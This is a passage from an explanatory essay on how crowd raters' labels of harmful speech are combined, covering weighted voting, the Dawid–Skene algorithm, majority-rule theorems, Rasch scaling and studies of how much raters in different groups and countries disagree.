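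A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. One 90% rater can therefore outvote five 60% raters, but not six. Someone who guesses at random gets zero. A rater who is right 40% of the time gets −0.41, so the rule counts a "harmless" label from this rater as weak evidence of harm.

A negative weight makes sense for a rater who has misread the scale and is answering backwards, but less sense for one who doesn't know what the brackets mean. That rater labels coded insults harmless, but also correctly labels ordinary comments harmless. A single accuracy figure doesn't show this difference, so it is better to measure separately how often the rater flags harmful comments and how often they flag harmless ones.

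Suppose that raters flag 40% of coded insults and 5% of innocent comments. Each flag then multiplies the odds that a comment is harmful by eight, while each "harmless" label multiplies them by about 0.63. If three of ten raters flag a comment, their labels together multiply the odds by about 20. This raises the probability of harm to about 17% if one in a hundred comments is harmful, and to about 84% if one in five is. A majority vote labels the comment "harmless" in both cases.

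### Estimating reliability without an answer key

These calculations need each rater's accuracy, which a project seldom knows. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate it from the answers alone. They had in mind several doctors examining the same patient, but the method later became a standard tool for crowd labels. For harmful speech, it goes like this:

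1. For each comment, take the share of raters who flagged it as a first guess at the probability that it is harmful.
2. Treat those guesses as correct. Estimate how often each rater flags harmful comments and how often they flag harmless ones, and estimate what proportion of all comments is harmful.
3. Use these rates to recalculate each comment's probability with Bayes' rule, so that answers from more reliable raters count for more.
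4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

This method deals effectively with carelessness. Someone who clicks at random flags harmful and harmless comments equally often, so their answers soon stop affecting the result. But the method has no outside source of truth, so it estimates raters' reliability largely from how well they agree with each other.

Suppose that five raters judge ten comments, and only rater E knows the code:

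| Comments | Correct answer | Raters A–D | Rater E | First guess | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 open insults | harmful | all flag | flags | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 coded insults | harmful | none flag | flags | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| 4 ordinary remarks | harmless | none flag | does not flag | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The first guesses add up to 3.6 harmful comments and 6.4 harmless ones. On that basis, raters A to D each flag 83% of harmful comments and no harmless ones. Rater E flags every harmful comment but also appears to flag 38% of the harmless ones. When the algorithm recalculates the probabilities with these rates, the chance that a coded insult is harmful drops from 20% to about 0.1%, and further rounds bring it almost to zero.

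E got all ten comments right and the others got seven, but the algorithm scores the others at ten and E at seven. If two of the five raters knew the code, the result would be the same. If three did, they would be the majority, and the algorithm would label all ten comments correctly.

The underlying fault is again the assumption of independence. Dawid and Skene's model treats raters' mistakes as independent once the true answer is fixed, so four good raters would be very unlikely to miss the same three insults. Under the model, it is much more likely that E is too quick to flag. The method can still favor a minority's answer if the majority has made enough mistakes elsewhere. A project can also improve the results by including some coded insults whose answers are already known, but this requires someone who understands the code.

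Other quality scores carry a similar risk. Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024), in *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, tested CrowdTruth, which scores raters partly by their agreement with others. They removed the lowest-scoring raters from two datasets of offensive or toxic comments. This excluded 8 Democrats, 9 Republicans and 8 Independents from one dataset, and 3 Democrats, 12 Republicans and 2 Independents from the other. Agreement among the remaining raters mostly rose, as one would expect after removing the people who agreed least. We can't tell from this rise whether the excluded raters were careless or had unusual views.

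Pandita and colleagues also considered hiring more Independents, who agreed most with everyone else and so looked like good value. They warned against doing so where people use dog whistles, which are coded attacks that most readers don't notice.

Munir and colleagues argue that statistical methods of this kind rest on a "noisy sensor" fallacy, because they treat legitimate differences of outlook as errors by a faulty instrument. That criticism is fair when there is more than one reasonable answer. The table shows a different failure. The coded insults really were insults, but four raters mislabeled them and the algorithm treated the fifth rater as the one who was wrong.

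### When there is no independent answer

Everything so far assumes that a comment is harmful or harmless before anyone votes on it. If "harmful" just means "what most of these raters call harmful", the majority can't be wrong, because there is no independent fact for it to get wrong. *Rousseau's General Will and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* makes this objection to a well-known reading of Rousseau. Rousseau held that citizens in the minority had been mistaken about the general will, and some theorists have used Condorcet's theorem to justify that claim. The article argues that the theorem doesn't apply because, for Rousseau, the majority's opinion constitutes the general will and isn't merely strong evidence of it.

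The theorem can apply even without moral facts that hold for all societies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a standard that people have constructed is enough, provided it exists before the vote. A site's written ban on racial slurs is one such standard.

The fact in question might also be what most people in a country would say, in which case the panel is a small opinion poll. If ten raters are a random sample and three flag a comment, the share of the population who would flag it could plausibly be from about 11% to 60%. So we can't conclude from three flags out of ten that most people would find the comment harmless.

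If there is no standard apart from the vote, majority rule needs a different defence, and fairness can provide one. The American mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only way of choosing between two options that meets four conditions:

- It gives a result, possibly a tie, for every set of votes.
- It treats all voters equally.
- It treats both options equally.
- If an option is tied or already winning and one voter moves towards it, that option wins.

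The proof is short. If all voters count equally, only the number of votes on each side can matter. If the options also count equally, an equal split must produce a tie. By the last condition, one more vote breaks the tie, and further votes for the same side can't undo the win.

May's theorem is useful mainly because it shows what someone has to give up to reject majority rule. The "any flag" rule treats the options unequally, since one "harmful" label outweighs nine "harmless" labels. Criminal courts instead favor acquittal, often requiring far more than a bare majority to convict, because they consider a wrongful conviction worse than a wrongful acquittal.

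Giving extra weight to the people a comment is about treats voters unequally. Equal votes are easy to defend in an election because every citizen has to live under the result, but raters mostly don't have to live with the comments they label. Equal votes within a panel also don't give people outside it an equal say. If a group makes up 10% of a site's users but 2% of its raters, majority rule among the raters isn't obviously fair to the users, even though it treats every rater equally.

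### Rude, likely to drive people away, and not toxic

Majority rule has another problem when a label depends on several judgments. Condorcet found a similar problem when he tried to extend his method to three or more options, where it could easily lead to contradictions, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Condorcet jury theorem*.

Under Jigsaw's published definition, rudeness alone doesn't make a comment toxic, because it must also be likely to drive someone away. Suppose three raters consider "Did nobody ever teach you to read?":

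| | Is it rude? | Is it likely to drive someone away? | Is it toxic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Rater 2 | yes | no | no |
| Rater 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | **no** |

Each rater has applied the definition correctly. But by majority vote, the comment meets both conditions and yet isn't toxic. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that when questions are logically connected in this way, no rule, majority vote or otherwise, can accept every consistent set of answers, treat all raters equally, treat all the questions alike, and always produce consistent results.

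A project therefore has to choose. It can ask raters only for the final verdict, which makes this comment harmless, or it can take a vote on each condition and apply the definition itself, which makes the comment toxic. (If either condition were enough, as in one reading of the instructions that Jigsaw gave its raters, all three people would call it toxic and the dilemma would disappear.)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that whether voting on the verdict or on each condition separately is more accurate depends on what raters are good at. Suppose that a comment is toxic only if it meets two conditions, and that eleven raters judge each condition correctly 70% of the time, independently. When a comment meets both conditions, each rater gets both right only 49% of the time, so a majority vote on the verdict is right about 47% of the time, while separate votes on the conditions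 give the right label about 85% of the time. But when a comment meets only one condition, separate votes wrongly label it toxic about 7% of the time, compared with about 1.5% for a vote on the verdict.

### Measuring hatefulness on a common scale

The most developed attempt at a common scale also uses questions about components of harm rather than a single verdict. In *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) wanted to measure hate speech roughly as a thermometer measures temperature. They collected 50,000 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit, and 10,000 American crowd workers answered questions about them, such as whether a comment was disrespectful, insulting or dehumanising, and whether it called for violence or genocide.

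Georg Rasch, a Danish mathematician, developed this approach for tests, where a pupil's score depends on both the pupil's ability and the difficulty of the questions. Later researchers added a term for the strictness of the examiner. In the version for hate speech, the comment takes the pupil's place:

$$\log\frac{p_{nijk}}{p_{nij(k-1)}} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k.$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds that rater $j$, answering question $i$ about comment $n$, gives answer $k$ rather than the next milder answer. On the right, $\theta_n$ is the hatefulness of the comment and $\delta_i$ is the difficulty of the question. Few comments call for genocide, for example, so that question is hard to score highly on. The term $\tau_k$ allows some steps between answers to be harder than others. The rater's severity is $\alpha_j$, a slightly confusing name because raters with higher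 severity give *fewer* hateful ratings.

For example, if a comment has a hatefulness of 1.5, a question has a difficulty of 0.5, and $\tau_k$ is zero, the odds are 2.7 to 1 that a rater with a severity of 0 chooses the more hateful of the two answers. For a rater with a severity of 1, the odds are even. The two raters will often answer differently, but the model can still attribute the same hatefulness to the comment. If three raters flag a comment and seven don't, the model's estimate of its hatefulness depends on whether the seven rarely flag anything.

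To compare raters who saw different comments, the model needs some overlap. Each worker rated 20 ordinary comments and 6 from a shared reference set, and each ordinary comment went to four workers. Kennedy and colleagues required raters to be consistent in their own way of rating, but not to agree. They point out that high agreement may just mean that everyone shares a bias.

The survey also gave raters some of the knowledge that outsiders lack, by underlining known slurs and adding a note on which group each might target. In Condorcet's terms, these hints raise $p$ for the comments where it is likely to be lowest. They can't help with coded terms that aren't yet in the dictionary.

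The scores for the example comments run from 2.69 for a call to deport or kill an ethnic group to −2.99 for a friendly remark by a bisexual user. A continuous score lets a site set different thresholds for different actions. But the model can only correct for differences between raters, so a comment that uses coded language gets a low score if nobody on the panel understands the code.

### Do raters share one ordering?

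The model also requires that the more hateful a comment is, the more likely it is to receive a more hateful rating. Raters may differ in how readily they call comments hateful, but apart from chance variation, they must all rank comments in the same order.

This could fail with the bracketed surname. A Jewish rater may find it worse than a stale joke about Jewish mothers, while someone who doesn't know the code finds the joke worse. Changing a rater's severity moves all their ratings in the same direction, so it can't reproduce both rankings. If most raters rank the joke as worse, the Jewish rater may look inconsistent. Kennedy and colleagues removed raters their analysis identified as low-quality, and such a filter could in principle treat rare knowledge as poor work, much as the Dawid–Skene algorithm did with rater E.

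Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, used the same dataset to test whether raters' severity depends on who they are and whom the comment targets. They estimated each rater's severity separately for comments about Black people and comments about white people. After allowing for the hatefulness of the comment, the typical Black rater's odds of choosing a more hateful answer were 1.42 times as high when the target was Black as when the target was white. For the typical white rater, the ratio was 0.97. Raters varied a lot within both groups, and they also differed by political ideology, religion, gender and sexual orientation, though not significantly by income or education.

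A second test looked for such a lean in each rater separately and found no significant one in most of them. This is weak evidence that those raters had no lean, because each rated only 26 comments, and not all of those were about race. The third test covered eight racial categories, and adding a term for every combination of rater race and target race significantly improved the model's fit. White, Black, Asian and Middle Eastern raters were significantly more likely to see hate in comments about their own group. Latinx raters weren't, even though the dataset contained many of their ratings.

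Raters do not all share one ordering, then, but for typical raters the error from assuming they do is modest. The figures of 1.42 and 0.97 correspond to a gap of about 0.4 on the hatefulness scale, so a typical Black rater and a typical white rater would rank a comment about Black people and one about white people in opposite orders only if the two comments were within about 0.4 of each other. This still matters in close cases, since the example comments for "dehumanisation" and "hostility" are only 0.33 apart.

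These tests may also understate the problem. They measure whether raters are stricter about one target than another, so they would not detect disagreement about which of two anti-Black comments is worse. They also average over many comments, most of which probably don't use coded language. Ratings can reverse more sharply between different kinds of text. According to an abstract reproduced by Paper Digest, Sap and colleagues (2022) found that people who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate African American English as toxic. A difference in strictness alone would have moved both ratings in the same direction.

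In *Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT*, Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues (2026) used the data to determine how many scales were needed. Ten raters judged whether each of 3,000 Italian comments about immigration was racist. One rater flagged 379 comments and another 1,575. Differences in severity could explain that gap, but the model divided the raters into groups of six and four, each with its own scale of racism, and the two scales had a correlation of only 0.60. Because the method assigns each rater to only one group, it could make a gradual spread of views look like a clean split. Still, the ten raters had similar social backgrounds, so a more varied panel might well need more than two scales.

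The two groups mostly agreed about crude stereotypes and neutral news reports. They disagreed more about opinionated political comments, where a remark could score high on one group's scale and low on the other's. A single score for such a remark has to follow one group's scale or fall between the two, where it may not reflect either group's view.

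## How far do people agree about which speech is harmful?

The ten Italian raters can show that one scale of racism isn't enough for their panel, but they can't show how much people in general disagree. Larger surveys in the United States and elsewhere suggest that people mostly agree about the worst content and about plainly harmless content, and disagree about much of what falls in between. Most of the disagreement is between individuals rather than groups. Two people of the same nationality or political party disagree almost as often as two people of different ones.

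People can agree about harmful speech in three ways. They might share a core of things that nearly everyone considers harmful. They might share an ordering, so that they all rank a death threat above an insult and an insult above a swear word. Or they might share a threshold for action, the point at which a site should intervene. Two people with the same ordering have different thresholds if one would remove the insult and the other only the threat. A label of "harmful" or "harmless" represents everyone's view only if they share a threshold, and the evidence for a shared threshold is much weaker than for a shared core.

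### Disagreement within the United States

For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Deepak Kumar and colleagues asked 17,280 Americans to rate 20 comments each on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The 107,620 comments came from Twitter, Reddit and the message board 4chan, and five people rated each one. All five gave the same rating to only 15% of the comments. Even among the 53% of comments with a median rating of "not at all toxic", all five raters agreed on only 28%.

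These figures overstate everyday disagreement, because the main survey drew heavily on the kinds of comments that had divided raters in a pilot. The pilot sorted comments by Perspective score. Raters agreed 90% of the time about the lowest-scoring comments and 80% of the time about the highest-scoring ones, but only about 65% of the time in parts of the upper middle range. Identical ratings on a five-point scale are also a strict test of agreement, since someone who chooses "slightly toxic" barely disagrees with someone who chooses "moderately toxic". Kumar and colleagues count 7.5% of the comments as causing widespread disagreement, but that includes any comment that one rater called "extremely toxic" and the other four called "not at all toxic".

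People agreed even less about why a comment was toxic. Raters could mark a comment as an insult, a threat, profanity, sexual harassment, an attack on someone's identity, or several of these. When all five raters found a comment toxic, they chose identical categories only 0.4% of the time.

Kumar and colleagues also compared the ratings with Perspective's scores. Only about half of the comments that Perspective scored at 0.9 or higher had a median rating of "moderately toxic" or worse. (The paper gives 45%, 50% and 51% in different places.) If a score of 0.9 meant that nine readers in ten would find the comment toxic, as Jigsaw's documentation implies, nearly all of these comments should have reached that rating. Part of the gap arises because the comparison counted "slightly toxic" as not toxic.

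Some of the disagreement in any such survey is noise. Suppose five raters hold the same opinion about every comment, but each clicks the wrong button one time in ten. They will be unanimous only 59% of the time, so about four comments in ten will appear disputed even though nobody disagreed.

In *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (2021), Mitchell Gordon and colleagues tried to remove this noise and examine the disagreement that remains. Kumar and colleagues cite them for the idea that disagreement between raters may explain why classifiers do very well on benchmarks but disappoint in practice. Benchmarks score a classifier against the consensus label, while users judge it against their own opinions. If three people in ten reject the consensus label on a comment, a classifier that reproduces the label will still look wrong to those three.

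Another way to reduce the role of luck is to ask far more people about each text, as DICES, a dataset about chatbot safety, does. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports that one part of the dataset has 350 conversations and 104 raters, who gave 36,050 of the 36,400 possible ratings. If 30% of people would object to a conversation, a panel of five will produce a majority against it about 16% of the time by chance. With 104 raters this practically never happens. A split among them therefore reflects a real division in the pool of raters rather than which five people happened to see the conversation.

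Pandita and colleagues found that American raters agreed with members of their own political group about as little as they agreed with everyone else. The raters judged 2,338 comments on YouTube videos from CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.18 among Democrats, 0.14 among Republicans and 0.21 among Independents. These scores are all very low, far below the 0.45 for personal attacks on Wikipedia. On a matching measure for pairs of raters from different groups, Democrats and Republicans each scored 0.15 with everyone else, and Independents scored 0.18.

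Republicans thus agreed with outsiders at least as well as with each other. The difference in these comments was small enough to be chance, but it was clearer in a sample from Kumar's survey, where agreement was 0.19 among Republicans and 0.24 between Republicans and others. People also did not reliably take offense when someone insulted their party. One comment swore at Democrats and suggested that they would soon be counting abortions as Covid deaths. All the Independents and 78% of the Republicans called it offensive, but only 66% of the Democrats did. These percentages probably come from very few raters, so the order of the parties means little, but a third of the Democrats on the panel did not call the comment offensive.

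### Disagreement between countries

The widest survey of opinion on severity, *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* (Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2021), covered 1,696 Facebook users in eight countries (Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Turkey, the United States and Vietnam). It included 66 types of content, among them drug sales, nudity and spam as well as speech. Each participant considered half of the types, presented as short scenarios, such as a post that calls people from a certain country insects. For each scenario, participants said how large a fine they would impose on the poster and how much Facebook should spend to remove the content immediately.

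Money is an unusual measure of harm, but unlike a five-point scale, it has no upper limit. American participants rated images of child exploitation almost 15 times as high as clickbait in money, but less than twice as high on a five-point scale of how upsetting the content was. In every country, severity rose slowly through the lower ranks and then steeply near the top.

The eight countries' rankings were similar, with correlations between pairs of countries ranging from 0.63 for Egypt and Vietnam to 0.89 for India and the Philippines. The true correlations are probably a little higher, because each type received only about 100 ratings per country and chance differences in who answered lower the correlations. The countries agreed most about the types at the top and bottom of the rankings. For example, clickbait came last or second to last in every country. They disagreed most about selling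 marijuana.

*Online hate ratings vary by extremes* (Salminen, Almerekhi and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar pattern for individual comments. Across 5,665 ratings of 1,133 social media comments, raters agreed more at the extremes of a hate scale than in the middle.

Countries' agreement about the most and least harmful types of content is partly a result of averaging ranks. A type can have an average rank near the top or bottom only if nearly every country ranks it there, but it can average out in the middle either because every country ranks it there or because half rank it near the top and half near the bottom. Still, if countries had no ordering in common, hardly any type would have an average rank near the top or bottom. Some types do, which is good evidence that the countries share part of an ordering.

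Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, recruited 1,061 raters in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States and gave them a definition of hate speech with examples. Five raters from each country judged whether each of 1,580 actual posts in English was hate speech, and their majority vote became that country's label. All five countries' labels matched for 56.2% of the posts, and four of the five matched for another 25.5%.

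A pair of countries gave the same label to 78.8% of posts on average, ranging from 74.0% for Singapore and South Africa to 83.7% for Australia and Britain. Most of the disagreement would have appeared without any difference between the countries. Lee and colleagues repeatedly drew two groups of five ratings for each post at random from all 25, ignoring nationality, and compared the groups' majority votes. These mixed groups disagreed about 19% of the time, compared with about 21% for an average pair of countries.

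The difference between 78.8% and 81% is far too large to be chance, as Lee and colleagues emphasise, and the gap is wider for some pairs of countries, reaching seven points for Singapore and South Africa. For most pairs, though, nationality made only a small difference to a disagreement that was already large. *Online Hate Interpretation Varies by Country, but More by Individual* (Salminen, Veronesi and colleagues, 2018) had reached the same conclusion from 18,125 toxicity ratings by crowd workers from 50 countries. *Seeing Hate Differently* (2025), which compares the same five countries, concludes that no single cultural factor can explain how people perceive hate.

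Another large dataset, *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024), contains ratings by 4,309 people in 21 countries, grouped into eight regions. Each person rated the offensiveness of 40 English comments from Jigsaw's datasets, and at least three people in every region rated each comment. Agreement within a region ranged from 0.09 to 0.14, and agreement between a region and everyone else from 0.09 to 0.11. North Americans agreed with each other slightly more than with outsiders (0.14 against 0.11), while in the region that includes China the two figures were the same.

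The political and regional results look much alike side by side:

| Groups and comments | Agreement within a group | Agreement with other groups |
|---|---|---|
| US political groups, cable-news comments (Pandita and colleagues) | 0.14 to 0.21 | 0.15 to 0.18 |
| US political groups, comments from Kumar's survey (Pandita and colleagues) | 0.19 to 0.29 | 0.24 to 0.27 |
| Eight world regions, comments from Jigsaw's datasets (Davani and colleagues) | 0.09 to 0.14 | 0.09 to 0.11 |

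Comparing along a row is safer than comparing down a column, because alpha depends on the mix of comments in a dataset. It measures how much closer two ratings of the same comment are than two ratings picked at random from the dataset. If a dataset contains death threats and recipes, raters can easily agree about which are worse, and alpha is high. If every comment is borderline, alpha can be near zero even among people who would agree perfectly about the threats and the recipes. Davani and colleagues took half of their comments from those that had already divided Jigsaw's raters, so the low figures in the last row don't show that people around the world hardly agree about which speech is harmful.

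### A core, an ordering or a threshold

These studies support the view that people in different countries agree about some harmful content, at least for broad kinds of content. In every country that Jiang and colleagues surveyed, at least one of the six types of content that people considered worst involved vulnerable people such as children. They name child exploitation and the killing of humans as subjects on which countries agreed. According to the University of Michigan's *More harm perceived globally regarding online harassment* (2023), people in every country in another study considered sharing sexual photos without consent the most harmful kind of harassment, but people outside the United States considered insults more harmful than Americans did.

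People agree less when the categories are narrower. Countries' rankings of "minor sexualization" differed by as many as 45 places, one of the two widest gaps among all 66 types, though one might expect it to rank beside child exploitation at the top of every list. This could be a real difference in values, or participants in different countries may have pictured different things when they read the scenario. Either way, Hume's warning about charity applies, because people can all condemn a wrong by name and still disagree about which acts count as that wrong.

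Threats probably belong in the core too, though there is less evidence for this. Nearly everyone condemns threats, but raters still have to decide what counts as one. For example, one comment in Kumar's survey told "Deep State participants" to jump off the Brooklyn Bridge. Participants marked it as both a threat and an attack on identity, but a reader could also take it as a crude way of telling people to get lost.

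There is also fair evidence that the countries ranked the types in roughly the same order. The correlations of 0.63 to 0.89 are too high for random ranking, but they leave room for many exceptions, and 18 of the 66 types had a gap of at least 33 places between two countries.

People who agree that a comment is toxic may still disagree about what to do about it. Kumar and colleagues asked participants whether they would want to see each comment, and whether any site should allow it. Participants didn't want to see 37% of the comments that they had rated at least slightly toxic. In 70% of the cases where they didn't want to see a comment, they thought that sites should ban it. 30% of participants would not have removed anything, including some who had rated a comment "extremely toxic". Someone who gives that rating but wouldn't remove the comment may see the same harm as someone who would,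 and disagree only about free speech or about who should respond. When asked who was most responsible for dealing with toxic content, 47% of participants named the sender and 27% named the platform.

Countries also seem to have different thresholds. For eight of the ten pairs of countries in Lee and colleagues' study, one country's panel called significantly more posts hateful than the other's. The eight-country survey provides no evidence on this, because Jiang and colleagues rescaled every participant's answers to the same range. That was a sensible way to compare fines in dollars and Turkish lira, but it erased any difference between people who would fine everybody heavily and people who would barely fine anyone.

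### Where the shared core ends

The share of comments that people agree about depends on which comments researchers collect. In a random sample of ordinary comments, most are harmless and most people can see that. In datasets of contested comments, full agreement ranges from 15% (five Americans giving identical ratings on a five-point scale) to 56% (five national majorities giving the same yes-or-no answer). The share that people agree is *harmful* is probably small. Only 1% of the comments in Kumar's survey had a median rating of "extremely toxic".

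It is easier to say which posts people disagree about. Lee and colleagues examined 400 posts that raters from different countries had disagreed about. They attributed 44.3% of the disagreement to ambiguity, most often sarcasm, and 37.5% to subjective reactions, such as the rater's own position on a divisive issue. In Davani and colleagues' data, raters from different regions disagreed more about comments that mentioned a religion, gender or sexual orientation than about other comments, even though many of the others came from a set chosen for disagreement. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) finds that 42.6% of the disagreement in the HateXplain dataset concerns whether a post is hateful or merely offensive. Raters mostly agreed that something was wrong with such posts but disagreed about how serious it was.

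Sampling limits all these results. Kumar's participants were American crowd workers with high approval ratings, and 71% of them were white and non-Hispanic. Lee and colleagues recruited American raters on one platform, Singaporean raters on another, and the rest on a third, so some of the differences between countries may be differences between platforms. Three raters are also too few to represent a region. On one comment about transgender athletes, four regions voted "offensive" and four "not offensive", but a repeat could easily divide the regions differently.

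Researchers can't fully avoid language problems when they compare countries. If everybody rates the same English comments, the study leaves out people who don't read English well, and those who do may be more alike across countries than their compatriots are. Some raters may also guess at comments they don't understand. In Davani and colleagues' study, about 6% of answers from North America, Oceania and Western Europe were "I don't understand this message", compared with about 2% from sub-Saharan Africa and the region that includes China. English comments from American websites are unlikely to have been clearer to Chinese readers than to American ones, so raters probably differed in how willing they were to admit confusion.

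Translating the material lets more people take part but changes what they are judging. *SEAHateCheck* (2026), which presents test sentences in Southeast Asian languages, reports from discussions with Indonesian raters that word-for-word translations sounded unnatural and that some insults didn't translate at all. One common word seemed too formal in Jakarta but not in Surabaya. Jiang and colleagues raise a deeper worry about their own survey. They took their 66 types from the rules of American platforms, so participants elsewhere could rank only the harms those rules already named.

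Software does not solve this problem. *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2024) found that Perspective gave German tweets about Covid vaccines a median toxicity score of 0.132, and English translations of the same tweets 0.012. *Cultural Targets, Structural Frames, Binding Morals* (2026) reports that hateful posts in three of Singapore's languages attack different groups but describe them as threats in similar ways. But language models labelled those posts, so the result concerns how people write hateful posts, not whether readers agree about which posts are hateful.

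### How much does identity explain?

Kumar and colleagues estimated how a person's traits change the odds that they will rate a random comment as at least moderately toxic, holding their other traits constant. The odds were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ participants as for others, 1.84 times as high for people who considered religion very important as for those who considered it unimportant, and 1.48 times as high for people who had been targets of toxic content as for those who hadn't. They were only 1.13 times as high for members of racial or ethnic minorities as for others. Men and women didn't differ significantly, nor did liberals and conservatives.

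An odds ratio of 1.64 is a smaller difference than it sounds. If 30% of other participants would flag a comment as toxic, about 41% of LGBTQ+ participants would, so the best guess for any one LGBTQ+ participant would still be "not toxic", as for anyone else. LGBTQ+ people made up 16% of the sample, and in this example the difference between them and everyone else would account for less than 1% of the variation in answers.

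Statisticians call the mistake of inferring an individual's view from a group's average the "ecological fallacy". In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested how much group averages help in practice. They trained a model on 5,002 of Kumar's raters, with a separate output for each rater so that it could learn each person's habits. Then they added a component shared by all members of a group, with groups based on gender, age, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they shuffled the raters into random groups of the same sizes.

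The predictions were scored with F1, which is high when a model finds most of the toxic ratings with few false alarms. The figures here average that score with the same score for non-toxic ratings. For men, the average was 68.0 without groups, 67.7 with real groups and 67.6 with random ones. For women, all three averages were between 62.2 and 62.4. No group of any kind improved the predictions significantly.

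This was a hard test for demographics, because the model had already seen each rater's own answers and had little more to learn from details such as age. The 2025 follow-up by Orlikowski and colleagues addresses this objection. They trained a language model on five datasets, including DICES and one of offensive Reddit comments, and gave it each rater's age, gender, race and education, an identifying number, or both. When the model predicted familiar raters' answers to new texts, the demographic details helped somewhat, but the number helped much more, and adding the details to the number made no real difference. The details barely helped the model predict the answers of raters it had never encountered.

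The researchers found that demographics had helped with familiar raters mainly when those raters had a unique combination of traits. If a dataset has only one Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description identifies her, and the model learns her habits without learning anything about Hispanic women in general.

Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) disagree in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, arguing that single traits are too crude but combinations of many traits do predict how people judge hate speech and toxicity. On hate speech, their best model reached an F1 of 0.725, compared with 0.415 for a model that used only the text and was trained on majority labels. Most of that gap depends on the software that turned the text into numbers. With two other standard programs, the text-only model scored about 0.70 and theirs about 0.71. On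 toxicity, the advantage with those programs was 0.03 to 0.04. Nearly all the raters in their hate speech test had also appeared in the training data, so a detailed combination of traits could again have identified individual raters. Their results are compatible with a small effect of demographics, but not with the large one suggested by the comparison of 0.725 with 0.415.

Grouping raters by moral values did not consistently produce more agreement than grouping them by region. Davani and colleagues sorted their raters into six groups by their answers to a questionnaire about moral concerns such as care, loyalty and purity. Agreement within one group was 0.18, higher than in any region, but within another it was only 0.07, lower than in any region.

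Kumar and colleagues also found that filters worked better when tuned to individuals than to demographic groups, though the evidence is weaker than it first appears. They tested different thresholds for the Perspective score above which a filter would hide a comment. The best single threshold for everyone matched participants' wishes 37% of the time, and a separate threshold for each person 68% of the time, which the paper reports as an 86% improvement. Thresholds for demographic groups improved accuracy by at most 20.6%, for age, and slightly reduced it for race. But the single threshold was so low that it apparently hid nearly everything, and only 35% of what it hid was unwelcome. A filter that hid nothing would have been right about two-thirds of the time, almost as often as the personal thresholds. The researchers also chose and tested each person's threshold on the same 20 answers, which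 makes personal thresholds look more accurate than they would be on new comments.

The composition of a panel can matter even when group membership only weakly predicts an individual's answer. Suppose 45% of other people would flag a comment. An odds ratio of 1.64 then implies that about 57% of LGBTQ+ people would flag it. By majority vote, a panel of eleven LGBTQ+ people would label the comment harmful about 68% of the time, compared with about 37% for a panel of eleven other people. With large enough panels, the two verdicts would almost always differ. The gap may also be wider for comments about LGBTQ+ people, since Kumar's odds ratio is an average over comments on every subject.

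## What do minorities lose when labels are aggregated?

Few comments go to a panel of eleven LGBTQ+ people. Most go to a handful of raters drawn from whoever signed up for the work, so a small group rarely has enough votes to decide a label. Other raters may outvote its members, which leaves a label that contradicts their judgment. A classifier may also flag harmless things that members write, which can get their posts removed.

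Majority vote is often blamed for both losses, and it is one cause of them. If a Black rater calls a harmless greeting friendly and four other raters flag it, majority vote labels it harmful. But classifiers also flag harmless comments because of how a research team collected its texts, what it hid from the raters, or what a model learned to associate with a word. Merging the raters' answers differently would do little about those causes.

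### How often can a small group win the vote?

Suppose that a group makes up 10% of the rater pool and that five raters, chosen at random, see each comment. The chance that at least three of them belong to the group is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.1^k\,0.9^{5-k} \approx 0.009,$$

or about 0.9%. The same calculation for other shares and a larger panel gives:

| Group's share of the pool | At least one member among five raters | Majority of five | Majority of eleven |
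|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 0.1% | below 0.001% |
| 10% | 41% | 0.9% | 0.03% |
| 30% | 83% | 16% | 8% |
| 50% | 97% | 50% | 50% |

Hiring more raters per comment makes a small group even less likely to form a majority of the panel, because a larger panel resembles the rater pool more closely.

Few comments in Kumar's survey were rated by several people from the same minority group. *Whose Judgments Count?* (Chen and Lee, 2026) counted who had rated each comment in the survey, where the average comment had about five raters. Black participants made up 13% of the pool but supplied three or more ratings on only 1.5% of comments, and more than half of the comments had no Black rater. Lesbian, gay and bisexual (LGB) participants, 17% of the pool, supplied three or more ratings on 3.0% of comments, and Asian participants, 6% of the pool, did so on 0.3%.

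A group can influence a label without being a majority if enough other raters agree with it. Suppose a group makes up 10% of raters, and all of its members flag a comment, as do 40% of other raters. A majority of five random raters will then call the comment harmful about 43% of the time, compared with 32% if the group reacted like everyone else. If only 10% of other raters flag the comment, the group raises the chance from about 1% to 5%. So small groups are outvoted most reliably on comments that hardly anyone else objects to, such as coded insults.

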